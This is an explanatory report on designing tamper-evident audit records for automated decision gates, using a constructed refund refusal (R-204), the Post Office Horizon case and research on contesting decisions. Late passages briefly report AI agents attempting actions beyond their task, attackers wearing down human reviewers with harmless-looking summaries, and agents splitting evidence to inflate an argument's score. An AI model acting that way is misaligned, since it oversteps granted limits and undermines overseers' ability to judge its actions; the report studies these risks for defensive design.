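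Bindschaedler and colleagues arrange the keys in their recorder differently. A master secret produces a key for each batch of events, and the batch key produces a key for each event:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, always gives the same output for the same inputs. Deleting an event key therefore achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that erasure requires destroying the batch key or re-encrypting it. But anyone who still has the master secret can recompute the batch key by the same formula, so the master secret must be destroyed too. A batch of 100 refund rulings would also concern up to 100 customers, only one of whom may have asked for erasure. The researchers don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

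In aiAuthZ, Kodathala uses the term "crypto-erasure" for a method that does not destroy any key. When the retention period ends, a program clears the encrypted contents of a row, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction. The hash chain still passes its checks because its hashes cover digests of the contents, not the encrypted contents. But the master key still exists, so an old backup would remain readable. The digests also stay in the log, and if they are unsalted, someone could guess short contents from them.

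An auditor can still confirm that the decision took place and what its outcome was. The gate's short reason isn't encrypted, so it should survive too. For R-204, the remaining entry might name clause F but not the reading on 9 May. The refund desk could still count refusals under the clause, but it could no longer find out that this refusal relied on an old copy.

Whoever sets the deletion date also decides how long a decision can be challenged. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping logs. Beyond that, the retailer should keep the contents until the complaint deadline has passed, and suspend deletion for any case still in dispute.

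### Revealing only part of a record

An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand doesn't need to read the other 997. With Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, the operator can hand over only the keys for those three events, and the auditor can't use them to work out any others. But each key opens the whole event, and if a court compels the operator to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read everything in the batch.

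To reveal single fields, the operator has to commit to each one separately. Racioppi plans to do this for sensitive values in tool calls, although the system is unfinished. For three fields of R-204, it could work like this:

```
c1 = H(r1 || "fraud_flag: open")
c2 = H(r2 || "last_read: 2026-05-09")
c3 = H(r3 || "stated_reasoning: ...")

record hash = H(c1 || c2 || c3)
```

The retailer gives the customer's lawyer the first two values with their salts, but only c3 for the third, so the lawyer learns nothing about the agent's reasoning. The lawyer calculates c1 and c2, combines them with c3 and compares the result with the hash in the refusal email. If they match, the two revealed fields are the ones the retailer originally recorded.

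The retailer can still read and contest the whole record, but the lawyer can contest only what the retailer reveals. If the retailer revealed the flag but withheld the time of the last reading, the lawyer would see a correct application of rule F. The names of the fields should therefore stay visible, so that an outsider can ask for a withheld one and take the request to a regulator or court if the retailer refuses.

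### Whether hashed and encrypted data are still personal data

Encrypted data remain personal data under the GDPR, according to Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025), a summary of the EDPB's draft blockchain guidelines. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed very little. The EDPB also warns that data that replace a person's identifier may still be personal data.

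PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* also reports that hashes without a salt or secret key generally don't protect data well enough, and that destroying a key protects the data only until somebody breaks the encryption. A retailer can renew an ageing signature, but it can't re-encrypt copies that other people already hold.

Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who has it. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. An EU agency had given the accounting firm Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders, with pseudonyms in place of names. The court held that such data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the shareholders.

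The EDPB applies this approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July. As Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains, the same dataset can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, the proposed Digital Omnibus reforms would add parts of the court's ruling to the GDPR's definition of personal data, a change the EDPB opposes.

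An outside auditor who holds only the retailer's checkpoints cannot realistically identify a customer from them, so the checkpoints are probably anonymous in the auditor's hands. The retailer also has the order database, so even after it destroys the flag and the salt, it may be able to identify the customer from the order number and time in the log. It should treat these remaining details as personal data and plan to delete them too, for example by starting a new chain every year and deleting each old chain as a whole when its last record expires.

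### Recording some decisions more fully than others

An operator can also limit what it stores by recording less about routine decisions. Solozobov's schema has three evidence tiers for this. The sizes below are estimates.

| Tier | Used for | Size per record | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Every decision | 200–500 bytes | Time, sequence number, hashes, type of decision, output, whether a person overrode it |
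| Sampled | Decisions that cross a threshold, such as high risk or low confidence | 2–5 KB | The above, with the inputs and a shortened account of the rules or model |
| Full | High-stakes or unusual decisions | 5–20 KB | All six groups of fields |

The sampled tier doesn't use random selection, despite its name. Each record includes its tier, so an auditor can distinguish a field the operator chose to omit from one the operator lost. If a person overrides an automated decision, the record must include who did so and why, whatever the tier.

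A retailer might well put refusals in the lightweight tier, since no money leaves the company. The record of R-204 would then be little more useful to the head of the refund desk than the single log line was, even though its hash would be valid.

The storage saved is often too small to justify this. The next table compares the refund desk, with 200 rulings a day, to a large marketplace with a million. It uses the upper end of each size estimate and assumes one uncompressed copy. In the mixed policy, 90% of records are lightweight, 9% sampled and 1% full, so the average record is 1,100 bytes (0.9 × 500 + 0.09 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 20,000).

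| Recording policy | Refund desk, one year | Marketplace, one year |
|---|---|---|
| All lightweight | 37 MB | 183 GB |
| Mixed | 80 MB | 402 GB |
| All full | 1.5 GB | 7.3 TB |

A year of the refund desk's full records would fit on a memory stick, and a year of the marketplace's would fit on a single large hard disk. Volume becomes a serious obstacle at much higher decision rates. Solozobov considers full records infeasible above roughly 100,000 decisions per second, which would fill about 173 TB a day at 20 KB per record.

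The mixed policy has a hidden cost when people contest decisions. If challenges had nothing to do with the tier, 90% of them would concern a decision with only a lightweight record. Suppose instead that the operator is good at predicting trouble, and that people contest 1% of the decisions in the upper two tiers but only 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million decisions:

- lightweight: 900,000 × 0.1% = 900 challenges
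- sampled or full: 100,000 × 1% = 1,000 challenges

About 47% of challenges would still concern decisions that have only a lightweight record. The challenge rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever the lightweight tier is very large.

It is safer to record every refusal in full and delete the detail once the time for a challenge has passed. The retailer then holds more data for a while about customers who will never complain, but it can reduce this by leaving out whatever the ruling didn't depend on. The model's stated reasoning is a good candidate for omission from a gate's record, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it from their log partly for privacy.

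### Who may read the record

Full records are easier to defend if few people can read all of them. Each reader of R-204 needs a different part.

| Reader | Fields to show | Fields to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The clause, the flag, when the gate last read it, how to object | Prompts, names of staff |
| Refund desk | All inputs, the result for each rule, any override | The fraud team's reasons for the flag |
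| Engineer who looks after the copying job | Times, versions, errors | The customer's identity, the amount |
| Outside auditor | The complete record of the cases under review | Other customers' records |

The software should also log every time someone opens a record. Reading a record doesn't alter it, so a hash chain can't reveal that someone has read it, and an employee could browse a neighbour's refunds without leaving a trace. An access log would expose this and, if records leaked, show the retailer who had opened them. It would also help the customer by showing whether the reviewer who rejected her complaint had opened R-204.

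Whenever someone reads a decision record, a second log should show who read it, when, which fields they read and why. People who read decision records shouldn't be able to edit this log, and reading it should also create an entry. The log can't show what an auditor does with a decryption key after receiving it. It also contains personal data about staff, so it needs its own deletion date.

### How staff respond to records of their work

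Records made for accountability can change the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of office attendance. When employers used entry badges to enforce attendance rules, some employees badged in, stayed briefly and left. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

To find out how common such effects are, the researchers surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries. They first recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. From this group, they invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until they had 100 responses. The questions were mostly multiple choice, with optional comments that the researchers grouped by theme.

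| Statement about the respondent's organisation | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation | 58% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees have pushed back against record-keeping or evaded it | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
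| It has to record information that it would prefer not to | 16% |

Of the 58 people who saw a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive, and one said staff had become more careful when recording orders and customer details. Others described colleagues who became depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

Chappidi and colleagues list ways staff might falsify records, such as adjusting the timing or contents of an entry, delaying it or making it up. One survey respondent gave a first-hand account of colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The survey doesn't measure how often people falsify records.

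The figure of 23% is also a rough estimate. It combines open objections with secret evasion, and the respondents were describing other people's behaviour. Most had no more than five years' experience, and nobody checked what they said about their jobs. They were volunteers from a paid website rather than a random sample, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The survey is good evidence that resistance happens, but not a reliable estimate of how much a particular retailer should expect.

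Outside checkpoints could expose the bulk changes, but not a false reason that a manager typed in at the start. Automatic fields, such as the time of the last flag reading, are safer in this respect because they don't depend on anyone's wish to look good.

A manager's approval does depend on it. If the retailer ranks managers by how quickly they clear cases, managers have a reason to approve R-204 without reading it and enter a stock explanation. Solozobov suggests that a very short time between the system's output and a person's override may reveal this kind of rubber-stamping. But a manager who knows about the measure can leave the case open for ten minutes before clicking, much like the employees with their badges. The retailer could instead restrict the use of such records for monitoring staff, as Chappidi and colleagues suggest, which gives managers less reason to make the records look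 good.

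## Filing, reviewing and settling a challenge

The head of the refund desk knows that a stale flag blocked R-204, but the customer still doesn't have her €1,800. Somebody has to rule on whether the refusal was wrong, and the retailer then has to correct the consequences.

Lyons and colleagues piece together the usual steps of a challenge from the submissions they studied. A person learns that there was a decision and that she can contest it. She receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new decision, which she may be able to contest in turn. None of the submissions described how she should ask for the review, for example through a web form or by letter, though this can decide whether anyone gets one at all. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, in which 230 had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of them had trouble because platforms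 often gave no instructions, and some complained that they never got an answer.

### What a challenge has to state

A challenge should identify the decision by its record number and state its grounds. Four grounds cover most disputes about a gate, and each has its own remedy.

| Ground | Example at the refund desk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The gate used an old copy of the fraud flag | Correct the input and have the gate rule again |
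| Wrong rule | The gate applied version 6 of the policy after version 7 came into force | Apply the version in force at the time |
| Wrong application | The gate counted 61 days since delivery when there were 20 | Repair the gate and run it again on the same inputs |
| Lack of authority | An agent with a €1,000 limit issued a refund of €3,000 | Cancel the decision and give the case to someone with the authority |

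A challenge for lack of authority can succeed even if the decision was sensible. A manager might well have agreed to pay the €3,000, but she has to make that decision herself.

Customers shouldn't have to learn these categories. If a customer writes that the fraud team has already cleared her, she has stated a ground for her challenge, and staff can enter the code for it.

Aler Tubella and colleagues want regulators to approve an operator's written rules in advance, so that the operator could dismiss a complaint by showing that it had followed them. Reviews would be quick and predictable, but a customer who thinks 60 days is too short for returning a faulty fridge would always lose, because the gate counts the days correctly. The retailer should send her complaint to whoever owns the policy instead of closing it as unfounded.

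### R-204 from refusal to payment

Every step in the review of R-204 creates a new record that refers to the original, which stays as the gate wrote it.

| Record | Date | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-204 | 12 May | Refusal | The gate refuses €1,800 under rule F |
| R-204.1 | 13 May | Challenge | Wrong input: the fraud team cleared the flag on 10 May |
| R-204.2 | 13 May | Hold | Nobody may delete R-204, the flag's history or the copying job's log |
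| R-204.3 | 13 May | Assignment | A reviewer from the complaints team takes the case |
| R-204.4 | 15 May | Review ruling | The finding under F falls, but rule A still bars payment |
| R-204.5 | 15 May | Correction | The gate's current copy of the flag now reads "closed" |
| R-204.6 | 18 May | Approval | A manager reads the case and approves the agent's new proposal |
| R-231 | 18 May | New gate ruling | The refund meets F, A and T, so the gate allows it |
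| R-204.7 | 19 May | Payment | The payment provider confirms €1,800 and the desk informs the customer |

The hold comes early because the logs may expire before the reviewer opens them. It should cover the other systems too, since R-204 alone can't establish when the fraud team cleared the customer.

The head of the refund desk is the wrong person to review the case because she brought the challenge and the agent proposed the refund under her authority. The engineer who maintains the copying job also has an interest in the outcome. Lyons and colleagues report that many submitters wanted a reviewer from outside the organisation, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Others considered internal review more practical, because the operator can reverse its own decision. Going to court is slow and expensive, but Adobe warned that even internal review could burden small businesses. In a shop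 with three employees, everyone may have been involved, and the shop would then need to ask an outsider.

The reviewer compares the flag in R-204 with the fraud team's history and writes his ruling:

```
{
  "record_id": "R-204.4",
  "refers_to": "R-204",
  "answers": "R-204.1",
  "reviewer": "complaints-reviewer-2",
  "ground": "wrong input",
  "compared": {
    "gate_used": "open",
    "fraud_team_history": "closed since 2026-05-10"
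  },
  "clause_F": "finding set aside",
  "clause_A": "not met: no approval on 12 May",
  "outcome": "correct the flag; seek approval; propose again"
}
```

The ruling has a separate result for each clause. If it recorded only "challenge upheld", a colleague might pay the refund at once and break rule A. The "compared" field also shows what the reviewer looked at, which an approval button would not.

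Rule T's 60 days run from delivery on 22 April to 21 June. If the review took six weeks, the gate would count the days correctly and refuse the new proposal. The customer would then lose her refund because of the retailer's delay, unless the policy pauses the 60-day count while a challenge is open.

Payment doesn't correct every effect of the refusal. The customer's file may still contain the note "refused, fraud flag". The desk should add the outcome beside the note and send the outcome to any other system that received the refusal. If the refusal caused a loss, such as a bank charge, the customer may also be due compensation.

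Changing "refuse" to "allow" in R-204 would be quicker, but the log would then show the gate allowing a refund with an open fraud flag and no approval, which never happened. The hash in the customer's email would no longer match the record. The retailer would also lose the evidence of its gate's mistake, and any later count of refusals based on old flags would omit R-204.

### What the challenger needs to see

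The head of the refund desk could write a precise challenge because she had the record, while the customer had only an email. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations do not give a person enough to overturn a decision by a machine-learning model, such as a bank's credit model.

Suppose an explanation shows that, for people like the applicant, asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. This odd pattern suggests that the model is wrong about somebody, but most models are, and this one may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common explanation methods can at best reveal an error somewhere among similar cases, even if the applicant is right about what is odd. Applicants are sometimes wrong about this. For example, two applicants aged 17 and 18 may look almost identical on paper, yet a bank can have good reason to lend only to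 the older one.

Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore give challengers four other things:

- the information about them that the model used;
- a limited number of queries, to see what the model would decide with different inputs;
- a chance to submit information that the model did not consider;
- notice of whether equally good models disagree about them.

An applicant can use the record's contents and queries to the model together. If a bank refuses her and its file contains a court judgment against another person of the same name, she can query the model with the judgment removed. If the model then approves her, the bank can defend the refusal only by disputing its own model's output.

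New information is harder to handle. A student accused of cheating may have early drafts and a version history, but the detection model can't take them as input. A person has to decide how much weight to give them, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect the decision to end in negotiation.

To find out whether models disagree, the bank trains many of them by the same process and varies choices that nobody can fully justify, such as the random starting values. Suppose that 100 models perform about equally well, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. The estimated chance that a model produced this way is wrong about her is then at least:

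min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

Seventy of the models are wrong if she deserves the loan, and 30 are wrong if she doesn't. The calculation assumes that her data are correct, and it doesn't show which group is right. A split like this is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to approve the loan, because most of the models still produce a refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that all this could burden operators. Each extra model would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability, access to the data and the model could expose trade secrets, and staff would have to answer every submission. But they argue that a right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and that an operator who can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

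The four differ a lot in what they require of the operator. An operator with a decent audit record can show people their inputs almost for free. Staff can run the queries on a customer's behalf, which keeps the model private. Training 100 models is expensive, but the bank can reuse them for every applicant until it replaces its credit model. The work of handling extra information is the hardest to limit, because each submission takes up a person's time.

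The customer in R-204 would need only the first two. Her inputs include the stale flag, and a query with the flag closed would show that the refund still needs a manager's approval.

This account works best when both sides want the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues do not say who should supply the evidence or mediate when the operator would rather not find out that it was wrong.

### Horizon and the audit data that the Post Office did not consult

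The UK Post Office was in that position for years. Its Horizon system, introduced in 2000 and run by the technology company Fujitsu, was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Subpostmasters, who managed the local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have left. If they had less, the Post Office blamed their carelessness or dishonesty. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that some people were held responsible for small sums, while others went to prison for crimes they had not committed.

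A group of subpostmasters sued. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times.

Much of the evidence needed to investigate such disputes already existed. A protected audit store recorded what happened in each branch, down to individual keystrokes, but subpostmasters had no access to it. They had reports and transaction logs, and the logs were available for only 42 days, later extended to 60. Subpostmasters could print the logs on till rolls, but one Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for a busy day would be. Fraser concluded that subpostmasters could not investigate the shortfalls properly without the Post Office's co-operation.

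The Post Office could request the audit data from Fujitsu, but it relied on a separate set of management data to decide how to handle a discrepancy, without consulting the full audit data first. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond a yearly allowance, and some internal documents suggest that this discouraged the Post Office from asking. Fraser did not accept the charge as an excuse. He agreed that nobody needed to check the audit data for every routine correction, since in many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 of them. But he could think of no sensible reason to ignore the data once a subpostmaster disputed the account, especially in a criminal case.

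In October 2012, the management data indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's phone bill payment of £76.09. The Post Office told him to make up the difference. He did, but he denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data later showed that he had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and Fraser points out that the mistake would never have emerged if the subpostmaster had paid without disputing it.

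Fraser considered the audit store by far the best evidence of what had happened, but he mentioned gaps and duplicate entries in it. Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and in the older version of Horizon an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu had no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when these users logged on and off. A subpostmaster who suspected a remote change would have found little in these logs to support a challenge.

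The Post Office also missed chances to review its own position. In July 2016, its chief executive asked for a point-by-point answer to a published complaint about Horizon. Later that day, staff were told to stand down, and the reason is blacked out in the emails the court saw.

The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that managers who should have known about Horizon's faults "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). That volume deals mainly with the harm to people and their compensation. The other five volumes, which cover the events themselves, were still some months from completion in July 2026, according to the inquiry's chair (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The details about access to audit data therefore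 come from the judgment.

The retailer has a fairly cheap way to avoid repeating the Lepton case. It should require reviewers to open the audit record in every disputed case, and it should send customers their part of the record for free.

### Arguments that a steward can reject

One fact settled the main question in R-204 and at Lepton, but other disputes involve several pieces of conflicting evidence. Akhtar and Freeman propose a way to contest decisions based on such evidence before they take effect. AI agents read different parts of the evidence and submit arguments for or against each possible answer. Each argument has a source and a base score between 0 and 1. A data steward, the employee responsible for the quality of the data, can accept, reject, change or add arguments. The software recalculates the result after each change, and nothing enters the database until the steward has finished.

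The strength of an argument x depends on its own base score, τ(x), and on the arguments around it:

fₜ₊₁(x) = σ(τ(x) + α Σ fₜ(y) − α Σ fₜ(z))

Here y stands for each argument that supports x, and z for each one that attacks it. Arguments on the same side support each other and attack those on the other side. The weight α is 0.3, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from the base scores and runs ten times, after which the strengths barely change. An answer's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus that of the arguments against it, and the answer with the highest margin wins.

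Akhtar and Freeman work through an invented warranty claim. A ventilation unit reported a temperature fault, and a technician replaced the temperature sensor, but the fault remained. The technician noted a loose linkage on the damper, a flap that controls airflow. The company must record whether the cause was sensor drift or a damper linkage failure. The agents submit five arguments about the sensor.

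| Argument | For or against sensor drift | Base score | Strength after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: The claim has a temperature fault code | For | 0.70 | 0.683 |
| S2: The technician replaced the sensor | For | 0.65 | 0.673 |
| S3: The title of a service bulletin mentions sensor drift | For | 0.80 | 0.703 |
| S4: The damper did not move when commanded | Against | 0.75 | 0.576 |
| S5: The bulletin does not cover this unit | Against | 0.75 | 0.576 |

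The first round for S1 looks like this:

σ(0.70 + 0.3 × (0.65 + 0.80) − 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.75)) = σ(0.685) = 0.665

After ten rounds, the margin for sensor drift is 0.683 + 0.673 + 0.703 − 0.576 − 0.576 = 0.907. The margin for the linkage is 0.839, so without a review the software would choose the sensor.

The steward notices that the bulletin covers only serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, but this unit's ends in 2407. She rejects S3 and adds an argument that replacing the sensor did not fix the fault. The sensor's margin drops to −1.016 while the linkage's stays at 0.839, so the result changes to a linkage failure. S3 stays in the record, along with her reason for rejecting it.

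Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores to illustrate the method, so the margins don't measure how likely either cause is. The formula also gives a lot of weight to an argument just for being present. Setting S3's base score to zero would lower the sensor's margin only to about 0.65, while removing S3 and changing nothing else would lower it to about −0.04. An agent could therefore strengthen a weak case by splitting one piece of evidence into several arguments. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge this risk and note that S1 and S2 come from the same warranty claim.

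Akhtar and Freeman's working software covers only part of their design. It runs the full process for one sensor label in an invented building, and the agent that writes an argument also sets its score. At one point, the screen shows two answers with margins of 0.045 and 0.044 as 1.00 and 0.99, which a steward could mistake for near certainty. If she edits an argument twice, the second edit overwrites the first, so the history of her review is incomplete. Akhtar and Freeman report no user trial and have not measured whether the process leads to better decisions or how much work it adds.

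The refund desk does not need such scores in R-204 because Rule A requires a manager's approval, and no number of good arguments should replace that approval.

### Whether reviewers overturn the right decisions

A reviewer who reverses every decision corrects all the mistakes but also undoes all the correct decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, therefore looks at whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A useful study has to report how people respond to both kinds of advice.

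In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't help them override wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suppose reviewers behaved like this with 1,000 decisions, of which 100 were wrong.

| | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned |
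|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40 of 100 | 271 of 900 |
| With explanations | 38 of 100 | 229 of 900 |

The explanations would save 42 correct decisions, but someone with a justified complaint would be no better off.

An explanation also can't help someone who doesn't read it. In the user study in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that not all of them did.

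Knowing the subject offers some protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on questions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more wrong decisions than people who saw none. The crowd workers were more easily misled than the tutors in most conditions, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only its written reasoning. This is another reason to keep a model's stated reasoning off the first screen a reviewer sees.

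An operator can also ask its reviewers what they relied on. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could accept the AI's verdict or do more research. For each decision, they reported whether they had based it on the verdict, the AI's stated certainty, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. If reviewers answered honestly, the same question on a review form would show the retailer which rulings they based on the recorded inputs and which on the agent's account of those inputs.

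These experiments tested whether people accept advice, which is different from reviewing a challenge. A reviewer of R-204 starts with the specific claim that the flag was out of date, and can check it. This should make the mistake easier to find, but the studies don't measure how much easier.

Findings on how people respond to permission prompts are more directly relevant to the manager who has to approve the refund. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people decided whether to allow an AI agent's attempts to do more than its task required. With ordinary prompts, they approved 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%). People who had written their own permission policy approved 66.8% of those they saw, but they saw only the actions that their policy had referred to them, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

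*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than agreement. It recommends that prompts make clear what an action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also reports Microsoft's view that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. The €500 limit in rule A already works this way by keeping small refunds away from managers, which leaves them more time for cases like R-204.

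The retailer can test its own reviewers by mixing invented challenges with real ones, half against refusals that relied on a stale flag and half against correct refusals. If a reviewer overturns 15 out of 20 in the first group and 2 out of 20 in the second, the review works reasonably well. If he overturns 15 and 14 respectively, he is probably granting most complaints without checking the flag.

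## Using records to revise a policy

The customer in R-204 has her refund, but the gate will make the same mistake the next time the copying job fails. To prevent that, the retailer has to change the system and perhaps the policy. It can use its records at each step:

1. Group the challenges by the constraint that failed.
2. Decide whether the rule, its inputs or its application was at fault.
3. Draft a new version of the policy.
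4. Replay it, which means applying the new version to recorded inputs to see which outcomes would change.
5. Have somebody approve it.
6. Release it.
7. Find earlier decisions to reopen.

### What a group of challenges shows

A reviewer can diagnose one case by comparing its record with the original sources and the written policy. A group of cases adds evidence about the cause. If challenges under rule F suddenly rise after 9 May, the copying job has probably failed, but if they arrive steadily all year, the rule itself is more likely to be the cause.

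Running the same rules on different programs can also help distinguish a bad rule from a faulty program. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law and ran them through VeriWeave, a policy gate for AI agents, and through OPA and Cedar, using equivalent policies. Two people who had not seen the rulings then judged the cases separately and agreed on every one. Each program had sent for human review 30 cases that both people would have allowed, and had made no other mistakes. Since all three programs had the same result, the cause was almost certainly the policy, which was stricter than the two people.

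In R-204, an input was wrong. Rule F is sensible, but version 7 of the policy doesn't limit how old the gate's copy of the flag may be. The retailer should repair the copying job first. Adding an age limit in a new version would protect customers if the job fails again.

### Fixes that grant too much

Deleting rule F would be the quickest way to stop complaints about it, but would also let through refunds that the fraud team wants to stop. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied this kind of mistake in conventional computer systems. When a system wrongly refuses a legitimate user, the administrator should allow only the access that the user needs. Administrators often allowed much more, in many cases because they changed settings by trial and error until the refusal went away. According to *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan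 and Zhou, 38.1% of the cases in that study introduced a security weakness.

Xu and colleagues partly blame uninformative refusal messages. The head of the refund desk faced the same problem when she had only a log line and was tempted to raise the approval limit.

Shen and colleagues built a tool that switches access rules off and on to find the ones behind a refusal, then lists several possible fixes and what else each would allow. In one example, a student volunteer needs to read the applications for 2021. An administrator could add her to the staff group, but that would let her read every year's applications. The researchers gave 20 people five real access problems. With the tool, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62% less time. The study was small, and the tool shows both the failed rule and the side effects of each fix, so it's unclear how much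 each contributed to the improvement.

Newer research on AI agents mostly looks at how people initially grant permissions. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, and 23.4% said they would never give one permission to delete. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research papers and open-source systems and finds that few let users edit or revoke a permission after granting it, although most of the five commercial agents it examines do. Neither paper measures how often people grant too much when they repair a rule that wrongly blocked an agent, so the 38.1% figure is a warning for operators of agents rather than an estimate of their error rate.

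### Version 8 and the refusals in May

The rest of the R-204 example is also constructed. The retailer drafts version 8 of its refund policy, which changes only rule F:

```
Version 7:
  refuse if the gate's copy of the flag is open

Version 8:
  if the gate read the flag more than 24 hours ago, read it again
  if the new reading fails, refer the refund to a person
  refuse if the flag is open
```

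The second line of version 8 matters because the fraud team's system may be down when the gate needs it. Without that line, programmers would have to guess whether to refuse the refund or use the old value.

The desk then looks for refusals in May that were based on rule F alone. It applies rules A and T to the recorded inputs and excludes every refund that either rule would also have blocked. This leaves 40 refusals, and replaying version 8 on them gives three results.

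| When the gate last read the flag | Refusals | Result under version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of the ruling | 25 | The refusal stands |
| More than 24 hours before the ruling | 10 | The gate needs a new reading |
| No time recorded | 5 | Undecidable |

Replay alone can't determine how the 10 cases would end. The records contain the flag's old value, but version 8 depends on the value the gate would have found on reading it again. A program that reused the old value would report 10 refusals, and one that assumed the flags had closed would report 10 refunds, but the records don't support either assumption. The fraud team's history can provide the missing values if it shows whether each flag was open at the time of the ruling.

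R-204 isn't one of the 40, because nobody had approved it. Under version 8, the gate would have read the flag again, found it closed and still refused the refund under rule A. The reason would have been different, though, and the customer would have known on 12 May that she needed a manager's approval. The comparison should therefore show changed reasons as well as changed outcomes.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call such a comparison a decision diff and would sort the changed cases into newly allowed, newly referred and newly refused. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) adds a useful category for events that no rule covers.

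The desk should replay version 8 on approved refunds too. A copy can also be out of date because the fraud team has opened a flag since the last reading, and the gate may then have paid a customer under investigation. Hardly anyone complains about receiving a refund, so challenges alone would rarely reveal these payments.

### What past records leave out

Old records contain only the situations that arose. In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They changed the access rules for a random 10% of the resources in five real web systems, then replayed old requests to see which of the resulting changes in access they could detect.

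| System | Changes in access | Found by replaying old requests |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 930 | 739 |
| University course website | 303 | 242 |
| Research centre website | 710 | 106 |
| Research group website | 178 | 19 |
| Company web proxy | 4,861 | 0 |

Wikipedia's logs covered 18 years, while the company's covered only 1.4 days. When the researchers instead generated every combination of user, resource and action, they found all the changes on all five systems. This method works only if somebody can list the possible users, resources and actions.

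The retailer can easily test every combination of inputs to the refund policy. The flag can be open or closed, and its reading can be fresh, old or undated. The amount is either above €500 or not, an approval exists or doesn't, and delivery was within the past 60 days or earlier. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The retailer should also test the exact limits, such as a reading exactly 24 hours old. These tests show what version 8 would do in each situation, while replay shows how often each situation came up in May.

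Challenged cases are a poor guide to how often something happens, because people who challenge a decision usually have a reason to think it wrong. If customers challenged nine of the 40 refusals, and six of those nine involved an old reading, the retailer would conclude from the challenges alone that two-thirds of its refusals used old readings. Among the 35 refusals with a recorded time, 10 (29%) actually did, and the retailer would miss four of them.

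The full log is also selective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that it omits work that people diverted by hand or rejected before it reached the queue. If refund staff handle awkward cases themselves, the gate's records will make the policy look easier to apply than it is. Recording why each case went to the gate or to staff would let the retailer account for this later.

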